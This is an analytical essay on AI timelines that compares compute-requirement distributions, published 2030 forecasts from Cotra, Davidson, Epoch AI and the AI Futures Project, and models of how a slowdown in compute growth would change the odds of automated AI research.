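| Effective compute in 2030 | Median 10³⁶: σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 6 | Median 2 × 10³²: σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
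| Low: 10³¹ | 1% | 11% | 20% | 26% | 37% | 41% |
| Middle: 1.3 × 10³³ | 7% | 23% | 31% | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| High: 6 × 10³⁷ | 82% | 67% | 62% | Over 99% | 92% | 82% |

### Which input matters most

With a median of 10³⁶ and a σ of 4, going from the low case to the high one raises the probability from 11% to 67%. Nearly all of that increase comes from faster algorithmic progress. In the middle hardware case, raising the yearly rate of algorithmic progress from 2× to 10× raises the probability from 14% to 63%. With the rate fixed at 3×, going from the low hardware case to the high one raises the probability only from 18% to 27%.

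The choice of median also matters. Replacing 10³⁶ with 2 × 10³² raises the probability in the middle case from 23% to 58%, while tripling σ from 2 to 6 adds 24 points. The reference year for algorithms matters about as much as the hardware. Converting Davidson's median from 2020 to 2022 algorithms lowers it to about 10³⁵ and raises the probability from 23% to 31%.

The width of the range also determines how much a forecaster should react to compute news. An extra OOM of compute can add at most about 40/σ percentage points, which is 20 points when σ is 2 and 7 when σ is 6. A forecaster with a very wide range is being inconsistent if they change their forecast by 20 points because a company announced a data center.

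### Removing what developers have already tried

A lognormal distribution gives some probability to requirements that developers have already met. Assuming threefold progress a year, the largest runs of late 2026 reached about 8 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP, and AI research is still not automated. The simplest update is to remove the probability below that level and scale up the rest to total 100%.

With a median of 10³⁶ and a σ of 4, the deleted part holds nearly 4% of the probability. Moving that probability to higher requirements lowers the chance of reaching the requirement by 2030 from 23% to about 20%, because part of the 23% was for compute levels at which automation should already have happened.

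| σ | Median 10³⁶, before cut | After cut | Median 2 × 10³², before cut | After cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 66% | 64% |
| 4 | 23% | 20% | 58% | 48% |
| 6 | 31% | 22% | 55% | 37% |

Without the cut, widening the range around 10³⁶ keeps raising the probability toward 50%. The cut makes the probability peak at about 22% and then fall, because a very wide range puts more and more of its probability above the 2030 level or in the part that the cut removes.

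Applying the cut to the median of 2 × 10³² may count the same evidence twice, because Crox measured that figure from the models of late 2024 and it already reflects their failure to automate research. A forecaster who still thinks 2 × 10³² is the right median in late 2026 should choose a distribution that starts above the current level, rather than apply a cut that raises the median to 2 × 10³³.

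A sharp cut is also generally too crude. By Barnett and Besiroglu's reasoning, most people who saw a run of 8 × 10²⁸ fall well short would also doubt that 10²⁹ was enough. The failure also doesn't strictly rule out lower requirements, because developers may have had enough compute but trained the wrong kind of model.

Both published methods for replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one give probabilities below the sharp cutoff's 23%. Epoch AI's random-arrival model gives about 18% when applied to a single year of runs at 8 × 10²⁸. Cotra's gradual penalty, which fades out over four orders of magnitude, gives 14% if it starts from 8 × 10²⁸.

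A range of four orders of magnitude is probably too wide for 2026. Cotra's reasoning relied on AlphaStar having been so cheap that companies could easily have used much more compute. A developer that already uses more than 100,000 of the best chips for one run could not have used thousands of times more compute, so the fact that it didn't is weak evidence about requirements of 10³¹ or 10³² FLOP.

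The size of the update also depends on how firm the forecaster's view was. Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), gives an example in years rather than FLOP. Suppose someone gives AGI a 1% chance in the first year of research, and then 50 years pass without it. The yearly chance should drop to about 1 in 600 if that person had thought AGI would be either very easy or very hard, but only to 1 in 105 if they had been confident that 1% was about right. Davidson found both extremes unreasonable and preferred a figure between 1 in 150 and 1 in 200. Wide ranges for compute work the same way, which is why the cut removes so much more when σ is 6.

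When a forecaster combines several hypotheses, the cut should also shift weight between them. Rescaling Cotra's lifetime hypothesis to 100% on its own would hide the 30% of its probability that the cut removed. Cotra therefore accounted for the loss when setting the weights, describing it as almost a factor of two against the hypothesis, although a 30% loss by itself justifies only a factor of 1.4.

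### Lognormal, log-uniform or "none of the above"

A log-uniform distribution gives every OOM between two bounds the same probability and gives zero probability to anything outside them. To have the same median and standard deviation as the lognormal with a median of 10³⁶ and a σ of 4, it must run from about 10²⁹ to 10⁴³. A third option is to keep the lognormal but set aside some probability, such as Cotra's 10%, for the possibility that no amount of compute in the range is enough.

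| Effective compute in 2030 | Lognormal | Log-uniform | Lognormal with 10% for "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| 1.3 × 10³³ | 23% | 29% | 21% |
| 6 × 10³⁷ | 67% | 63% | 61% |

The log-uniform range gives a higher probability in the middle case because it has no tails, so it puts more probability a few OOMs from the median. It starts almost exactly at the level of late 2026, so it needs no cut, and it is fairer to compare its 29% with the 20% that the lognormal gives after the cut. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the shape, and nobody has detailed enough evidence about the requirement to choose between the two shapes.

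The lognormal is easier to defend as a description of what people believe, because few would say that 10⁴² FLOP is as likely as 10³⁶ but 10⁴⁴ is impossible. It also arises naturally when a requirement is the product of several uncertain factors, as in Cotra's formula.

Setting aside 10% has a small effect in 2030, but it caps the probability at 90% at any date, however much compute developers have. Setting aside 25%, which Cotra thought defensible, lowers the middle case to 18%. Cotra's charts show this share as a hump to the right of the evolution hypothesis, but its position is arbitrary and isn't used in the calculation, so a median or standard deviation read off the chart would mean little. The share should grow as attempts fail. If effective compute passed 10³⁶ without success, the original 10% would become 18%.

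### Does ignorance justify a wide range?

Many forecasters defend wide ranges on the grounds that they know so little. The full argument for a substantial probability by 2030 has four premises:

1. Nobody knows the requirement to within several orders of magnitude.
2. Someone who doesn't know a quantity should spread probability over every value that the evidence leaves open.
3. For compute, that means spreading it over exponents, with no OOM favoured.
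4. Effective compute will cross a large part of the open range by 2030.

The first premise is well supported. The two medians above differ by nearly four OOMs, and the medians of Cotra's hypotheses differ by 13. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) makes a similar case about dates. Informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that anyone making a narrow forecast has to assume most of them are wrong, and many of these informed people have wide ranges themselves. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

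A wide range of dates can come from a fairly narrow range of compute requirements. In the middle case, effective compute grows by about one OOM a year until 2030. If growth then slowed to one OOM a decade, a few OOMs of uncertainty about the requirement could produce decades of uncertainty about the date.

Yudkowsky's objection applies to the second premise. In his *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary opponent defends an estimate that evolution needed 10⁴³ operations. The opponent admits the estimate may be wrong, but says an unknown error is "just as likely to be in either possible direction", so forecasters should widen the interval and keep the centre. Yudkowsky replies that the direction of the error was predictable, because researchers look for the method that needs the least compute and their knowledge only grows. Widening the interval would still leave the forecast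 centred on a badly chosen number.

This is a good objection to centring a distribution on an upper bound, and the arithmetic supports it, since widening the distribution can't make up for a median that is much too high. The objection is less useful for choosing a better median. The essay also argues that scaling up the methods of the time might never have produced human-level intelligence, and Yudkowsky accepts that it is partly fair to reply that an estimate can't be both too low to work and predictably too high. Yudkowsky's preferred answer in such cases is "I don't know", which gives no probability for 2030.

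Davidson's 2021 report supports the third premise by assuming that each 1% increase in total research effort has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Open Philanthropy explains that this assumption reflects uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude and the idea that each 1% improvement in technology involves a similar amount of progress. But the assumption isn't neutral. Laplace's rule, a classic formula for representing ignorance, instead treats every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year anyone worked on it. Coefficient Giving reports severe problems with applying this rule to AGI and uses a more flexible family of formulas.

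The fourth premise depends on where the range ends, so a forecaster who claims to know nothing about the requirement still determines the probability by choosing an upper bound. In the middle case, effective compute grows from 8 × 10²⁸ in late 2026 to 1.3 × 10³³ in late 2030, crossing 4.2 OOMs. That is 59% of the open range if the range ends at 10³⁶, 38% if it ends at 10⁴⁰ (roughly Cotra's evolution figure in 2022 algorithms), and 26% if it ends at 10⁴⁵.

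The lower end of the range can matter just as much. Assuming a 1% chance of AGI in the first year, Open Philanthropy puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 12% if the count of failed years starts in 2000, 8.9% if it starts in 1956, and 0.22% if it starts in 5000 BC. Davidson considers the last figure misleading because the calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. Weighting years by population, economic growth or technological progress raises it to between 4% and 5%. This better measure of effort reduces the problem, but the answer still varies by a factor of two or three.

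Not knowing how much compute is needed is a good reason to avoid both very low and very high probabilities for 2030, but choosing between 26% and 59% requires evidence about the upper bound. The share of AI research that models already do is better evidence than any estimate based on counting worms.

### When the inputs move together

Effective compute is uncertain too. If log R and log E both follow bell curves, the σ in the formula becomes

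σ² = σ_R² + σ_E² − 2ρ σ_R σ_E

where ρ is the correlation between them. If the two are independent, uncertainty about effective compute simply widens the distribution. With a median of 10³⁶, a σ_R of 4 and a σ_E of 2, the reachable probability rises from 23% to 26%. With a σ_R of 2 it doubles, from 7% to 15%.

If low requirements tend to go with slow algorithmic progress, ρ is positive. This is plausible because a low requirement would mean that the algorithms of the reference year were already fairly efficient, leaving less room to improve them. Effective compute would then tend to be low when the requirement is low, making early success less likely. With ρ at 0.5, the 26% probability falls to 20%. With ρ at −0.5, as might happen if investors spend more when the requirement looks low, it rises to 29%. For the median of 2 × 10³², the same changes move the probability by one or two percentage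 points.

Cotra assumed this kind of link when forecasting dates. The requirement halved every three and a half years under the lifetime hypothesis, every three years under the short-horizon and genome hypotheses, and every two years under the others. Cotra capped total improvement by 2100 at two OOMs for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, rising to five for evolution. Epoch AI also caps future algorithmic gains, with a median cap of about five OOMs, but draws the cap independently of the requirement.

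The different speeds hardly matter by 2030, since over ten years they produce gains of 0.9 to 1.5 OOMs. The limits would matter more if algorithms improved threefold a year. Suppose they did, each of Cotra's hypotheses had a σ of 4.5, roughly the spread estimated earlier, and the largest run used 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The reachable probability for transformative AI would then be about 43% without limits and about 31% with Cotra's limits. A single limit of three OOMs for every hypothesis would give 32%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from having limits, and very little from their link with low requirements.

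Cotra's lowest limits already look wrong at that rate, because six years of threefold progress would have produced 2.9 OOMs of improvement since 2020.

Requirements based on recent models are more closely tied to the rate of algorithmic progress, because assuming faster past progress raises the requirement. If the median stays at 2 × 10³² with a σ of 4 regardless of the rate, the probability of reaching the requirement by 2030 rises from 44% with progress of 2× a year to 89% with 10×. If the median is recalculated for each rate, the range narrows to between just under 50% and 82%.

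## Published probabilities for 2030 and why they differ

Between 2020 and early 2024, forecasters who compared a compute requirement with the compute expected by 2030 published probabilities from 2% to 57%. Two of these figures come from Cotra's model, which Hadshar reran in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* with inputs from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. All the figures below are now out of date, but the forecasters published their inputs, which explain most of the differences.

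| Forecast | Made in | Event | Median requirement, in FLOP | Assumed growth | Probability for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 10³⁵, 2020 algorithms | Spending doubles every 2.5 years from 2025, algorithmic efficiency every 2 to 3.5 | 8% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs (Hadshar) | 2022 | Transformative AI | The same | Spending doubles every 8.4 years, algorithmic efficiency every 1.6 | 3% (1% to 6%) |
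| Barnett's judgement | 2023 | Explosive growth or an equally drastic change | 10³², 2023 algorithms | No single rate | 2%, later 5% and then 18% |
| Davidson's simulation | 2023 | Full automation of research and development | 10³⁶, labelled 2022 algorithms | Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year at first | About 12% |
| Davidson's simulation, aggressive version | 2023 | Transformative AI | 10³¹ | Simulated | 28% |
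| Direct Approach, last version (Epoch AI) | 2024 | Transformative AI | About 10³², 2023 algorithms | Spending roughly triples each year, algorithms improve about 2.5-fold | 57% |

Davidson's simulation reaches full automation of research by mid-2029 in 10% of runs, by mid-2032 in 20% and by late 2042 in half. Interpolating gives 12% for the start of 2030 and about 15% for the end of that year. Automating the whole economy takes only a few months longer in the fastest fifth of runs, so the 2030 figure is nearly the same for either event.

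### From 2% to 57%

Davidson gets a higher probability than Cotra, even though Davidson's event is harder to reach. Both started from nearly the same distribution for the compute required, and in both models effective compute grows by at most about 2.5-fold a year in the late 2020s, before counting any feedback from AI. Davidson's probability is higher mainly because, in Davidson's model, investment jumps once AI's economic value is clear, and AI then helps to improve chips and algorithms. In Cotra's model, spending and efficiency follow fixed curves regardless of what AI can do.

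The aggressive version of Davidson's model lowers the median compute requirement by five orders of magnitude but brings the median date for full automation forward by less than ten years, to 2033. Even a much lower requirement can take years to reach when effective compute grows slowly.

Barnett's probability was 2%, compared with 28% for the aggressive version, although his median requirement was only about one OOM higher. He was forecasting a change that would come after training, either world output rising 30% above its previous peak within a year or something equally drastic. He thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible in 2027, with perhaps a 15% chance that this much compute would be enough to train transformative AI with 2023 algorithms. But he expected testing, regulation, building hardware to run the AI, and slow progress in robotics to delay its effects by years.

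A critic replied that these delays couldn't explain a 14-fold difference, since even a 20% chance of avoiding them would lower the 28% only to about 6%. Barnett agreed that 3% to 6% would have been better and raised his figure to 5%, and later to 18%. He attributed the revision largely to the limits of the tool he used to draw his distribution. The 2% is therefore a poor measure even of what Barnett believed in 2023, and it is weak evidence about when AI could automate research.

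The Direct Approach model also reached its 57% through revisions. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the version released in May 2023 had a median of 2036. Epoch AI lowered the compute requirement in July. In October it raised the assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, by switching from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. At the middle of the new range, spending on one run would grow from $61 million in 2023 to about $120 billion in 2030 before applying the model's spending cap, compared with $4 billion under Cotra's inputs. The Direct Approach therefore assumes a requirement three orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's and about 30 times as much spending.

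### The superforecaster exercise

Hadshar kept Cotra's requirement distribution fixed, so the drop from 8% to 3% comes entirely from the growth inputs. The superforecasters predicted computing prices, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image recognition in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar converted these predictions into inputs for the model. The last column below shows each pair of inputs projected to 2030.

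| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' 2030 figure relative to Cotra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | $35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years | 70 times lower |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024, doubling every 4.1 years | 8 times lower |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubling every 2 to 3.5 years | Doubling every 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3 times higher |

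Hardware probably mattered less than the table suggests. The 8% appears to come from Cotra's 2020 model, while the hardware figure includes corrections she made in 2022 for a better chip (two to three times more computation per dollar), bulk discounts (another two to three times) and higher utilisation (about 1.5 times). Without them, her 2025 figure falls to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to the superforecasters' figure for 2024. With that lower figure, spending explains nearly all of the drop, and faster algorithmic progress offsets part of it.

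Most of the spending gap in 2030 comes from the starting level. The superforecasters' starting estimate is about 29 times lower, and their slower growth widens the gap only another 2.4-fold by 2030. Over longer periods, the growth rate matters more. Cotra's inputs give a 46% probability by 2050, while the superforecasters' give 20%, and Hadshar identifies the doubling time of spending as the largest cause of the differences in output.

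By 2023, two of the superforecasters' inputs had proved too low. The most expensive known training run had cost more than they predicted for the end of 2024, and computation per dollar was above the top of their 90% interval. Cotra's 2022 figure for computation per dollar was also too low, though by less. Her spending forecast for 2025 was still more than ten times the cost of any known run. Algorithms had probably improved faster than either Cotra or the superforecasters assumed, since Epoch AI estimated at the time that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every nine months.

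Some of these errors were avoidable. In a summary quoted by Hadshar, one team acknowledged that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data on chip prices, much of it from an outdated Wikipedia article. Other forecasters argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, or that technology companies were cutting spending. Cotra had worked backward from what a company might pay for a transformative model, which she put at about $100 billion by 2040. This gave her much higher numbers than multiplying current costs by a modest factor would have.

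The assumed compute requirement also affects the probability. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that, with the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070 and the Direct Approach gives 53%. Most of the 18-point difference comes from the Direct Approach's lower compute requirement, though the two models also handle some other inputs differently.

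### What changed in the 2025 update

Crox's update of Davidson's model separates growth from the requirement more directly. The original central run reached full economic automation in 2040, three years before the median of Davidson's simulations. Crox changed two things:

- **Faster growth.** Raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moved the date to late 2034.
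- **A lower requirement.** Lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP moved the date to 2032.

With both changes, the model reached full automation in late 2028. The combined saving is less than the sum of the two, because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower. Faster growth alone shortens the wait, measured from 2025, from fifteen years to about ten, and the lower requirement alone shortens it to seven. Applying both cuts proportionally would leave four to five years, close to the model's four.

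The reduction in the requirement had a larger effect than the change in growth, but it is also less certain, since up to two orders of magnitude of it may come from a difference in reference years. The growth change is based on measured trends, though the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain too.

Crox also built three scenarios outside the interactive model. The central one assumes that growth in compute and algorithms gradually slows, and it reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive one reaches it in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. Crox didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so they don't yield a probability for 2030. The aggressive scenario has almost certainly failed, since people still do most of the world's work in December 2026.

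In the central scenario, AI could automate a tenth of AI research by the end of 2025 and a fifth by the end of 2026. Anthropic's estimate of the share of work Claude leads was well below that path in February 2026 and slightly above it by August, though this work is supervised and so not fully automated.

### Growth through 2026

Cotra's 2020 inputs imply that the largest training run of 2026 would use between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the best estimate of about 10²⁷ for late 2026. The match is partly luck, because two errors pushed in opposite directions. Cotra expected a $1 billion run in 2025, whereas Crox quotes an estimate of about $400 million for GPT-4.5, but chips turned out cheaper than she assumed in 2020. The superforecasters' inputs imply about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2026, roughly 25 times lower than the best estimate.

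The Epoch AI model was closer on spending. Its October 2023 growth rate implies about $530 million for the largest run of 2025.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Her doubling times imply that algorithmic efficiency would rise three- to eightfold between 2020 and 2026. At 3× a year, one of the lower published rates, it rose about 700-fold. Effective compute in 2026 is therefore about two OOMs higher than she forecast, even though her hardware forecast was about right.

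Using current growth figures would at least double Cotra's probability for 2030. A rough reconstruction of her distribution gives about 15% with her 2020 inputs and 31% to 43% with current growth figures. Because her own figure was 8%, not 15%, the increase is more informative than the probabilities themselves.

Davidson's starting growth rate was also much too low. The largest training runs grew from about 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023 to about 10²⁷ in late 2026, which is about 3.4-fold a year. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives about tenfold growth in effective compute a year, close to Crox's 12-fold and four times Davidson's rate.

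### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed current forecasts that use effective compute. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would have to handle reliably, from three years of human work to one.

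In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published full ranges for the same milestone.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

This implies a probability by the start of 2030 of just under 90% for Kokotajlo, 60% for Halstead and 50% for Lifland. All three use the same model, so their probabilities differ because they choose different inputs and trust the output to different degrees. In April, for example, Kokotajlo thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months, while Lifland thought it was doubling every four and a half. The AI Futures Project lists this difference among the most important for their forecast dates.

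These probabilities are only for automating coding, but they are far above every figure from 2020 to 2024 except the Direct Approach's 57%. The forecasters could base their estimates of the required compute on AI models that already did some of the work, and they started from a level of effective compute that the older forecasting models had projected for later.

Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their probability of automated research by 2030 must therefore be well above half.

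The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration. The August version of the AI Futures Project's model assumed that AI was gaining 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's gains on its own version of the index had risen from about 15 points a year to about 29. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, its most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

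Such an unlikely outcome suggests a fault in the model, in METR's estimate, or in both. The forecasters mostly blamed the model. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a plausible rate for May made the median later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But many of these methods use the same METR report or Anthropic's own data on automation, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

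Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether that condition holds.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about whether this leads quickly to AI that surpasses experts in every field. This is a good reason to distrust the 35–65% figure, but not the forecast for automated research. His argument about compute for experiments affects both estimates, because the August forecasts need a smaller correction if AI contributed less than METR thinks.

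Other forecasters remain far apart. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who was at Epoch AI when it built the Direct Approach model. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. An intelligence explosion and full automation both go beyond automating AI research, so these forecasts can't be converted directly into a probability for it. Kwa's METR model, from earlier in 2026, puts 99% automation of AI research at about 2032.

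Several forecasters have shortened their timelines without giving a probability for 2030. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

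In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later shifted toward expecting faster progress. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, AI could handle jobs about 20 times as long as on METR's test tasks, while the author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it could handle only jobs a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. Those tasks are a better sample of research work, so the faster progress on easily checked software applies only partly to research.

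### Why forecasters adjust their own models

A compute model estimates something narrower than the overall probability of automating AI research by 2030, and most of these authors adjust its output or warn readers not to take it as their view. Epoch AI describes its 57% as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' overall judgement. The superforecasters' own forecast differed much more from the model's output. With their inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median was 3.75%. They probably rejected the model's assumptions and its distribution for the compute required, as Hadshar notes.

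The superforecasters' overall view isn't necessarily better, though. They defined transformative AI as 15% growth in world output within a year, and their median probability of it by 2100 was 3%, lower than their median for 2070. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed it would arrive by the end of 2072.

Lifland moves the AI Futures Project's dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved an earlier model's median for a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he thought that adjustment had been right. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% for January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035, because both figures seemed overconfident.

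Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident in August, because three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

Doubt about a model is a good reason to move a very high probability toward the middle, as Halstead did, but not to lower an already low one, a point made in criticism of Barnett's 2%. Unknown errors can also mean that AI arrives earlier than predicted. The acceleration that METR reported in November was a surprise in that direction.

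Deliberate delay requires a separate adjustment. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who accepts Halstead's 60% under that assumption, but sees a 25% chance that governments or companies would hold automation back past the start of 2030, should put the probability of automation by then at 45%.

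## How the odds change once compute growth slows

A forecaster with a requirement distribution and a projection of effective compute can work out how likely developers are to reach the requirement in any particular year:

yearly chance = probability per OOM × OOMs crossed that year

The middle case reaches about 1.3 × 10³³ effective FLOP in late 2030. Near that point, the bell curve with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP and a standard deviation (σ) of 4 OOMs has 7.7% of its probability in each OOM. Effective compute grows about 1.05 OOMs a year in this case, so the chance of reaching the required compute in a given year is about 8%. That growth rate is close to the tenfold yearly growth that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls a conservative estimate. If hardware growth then fell to 1.25-fold a year and algorithmic progress to twofold, effective compute would grow only 0.4 OOM a year and the yearly chance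 would drop to about 3%.

Both figures are shares of the whole distribution. If the requirement has not been reached by the end of 2030, they rise to about 11% and 4%.

In some published forecasts, the probability rises quickly at first and then slowly. In August 2026, Lifland put the probability of an Automated Coder at 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. That is a rise of about 15 points a year until 2030 and about one point a year afterwards. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this is partly because it expects growth in compute and human labour to slow, which spreads the later probability over more years.

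### "This decade or bust"

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used this arithmetic in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, to explain why he no longer thought it unreasonable to give a single decade so much of the probability of AGI. He had decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, whereas he expected over 10 in the 2020s.

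He argued that much of this growth can happen only once. Developers can go from million-dollar training runs to clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that, spending can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers have already specialised their chips for AI and moved to less precise arithmetic, and they can't repeat those gains. Algorithmic progress should slow too, because most of the talented people who could work on AI will already be doing so. He concluded that if all this doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out".

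The argument also assumes that the OOMs crossed before the slowdown are about as likely to contain the requirement as those beyond it. The table compares the average yearly chance of reaching the requirement over four years of growth at 1.05 OOMs a year with the average over the next ten years at 0.4 OOMs a year.

| Median requirement, in FLOP | σ, in OOMs | Fast years, 2027–2030 | Slow years, 2031–2040 |
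|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10³² | 2 | 15% | 3% |
| 2 × 10³² | 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 5% | 4% |
| 10³⁶ | 2 | 2% | 6% |

Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds for the lower median. With a median of 10³⁶ and a σ of 4, the yearly chance climbs from under 3% in 2027 to 8% at the end of 2030 before falling, so the average yearly chance barely differs between the fast years and the slow decade. In total, the slow decade has a 37% chance, compared with 20% for the four fast years. A forecaster who is more confident in 10³⁶ should expect better odds after the slowdown than before it. The "this decade or bust" argument therefore applies mostly to people who already think the requirement is close.

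The other weak point is algorithmic progress, which Aschenbrenner named as the largest source of uncertainty about the 2030s. Hardware growth will probably slow at some point, but the fall from 8% to 3% also assumes that algorithms will improve more slowly, and forecasters disagree about whether they will.

### If algorithms slow down with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which they do. It starts with two equations:

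Y = F(A × C)

A′ = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. A and C are algorithmic efficiency and training compute, as before. A′ is the rate at which A increases, X is the compute researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.

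Dividing the second equation by A gives a growth rate of k × X^λ/A^β. This rate can hold steady only if X^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X

where growth means the yearly increase on a logarithmic scale. If researchers' compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold a year if compute grew fourfold a year, and 1.9-fold if it only doubled. The slower compute growth would halve the growth of effective compute, from 1.2 orders of magnitude a year to 0.6. Under this model, a forecaster who lowers only the hardware projection accounts for about half of the slowdown.

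The link between compute and time horizon is based on the period from 2019 to 2025, when both grew at steady exponential rates. In the model, this is possible only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute.

To test this, the team used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share training methods. If the model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in each family. The team estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points.

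The line flattened slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The authors don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families. It also checks only the first equation. Models trained with fixed methods can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, the claim that matters most after a slowdown.

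The forecast then uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI can do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer still, and 50% reliability on one-week tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

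These delays depend on the model's stated assumption that only compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, automating the researchers' own work can't speed up progress, which rules out a software-only acceleration from the start. The model stops being accurate if such an acceleration begins.

An appendix adds human researchers as an input alongside compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff grows slowly. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour growing about 6.7-fold a year would make up for it. No company can hire that fast, but AI might supply that much extra labour.

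### How much automation would offset a slowdown

If hardware growth fell from 3.8-fold to 1.25-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, or twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, to keep effective compute growing by 1.05 OOMs a year.

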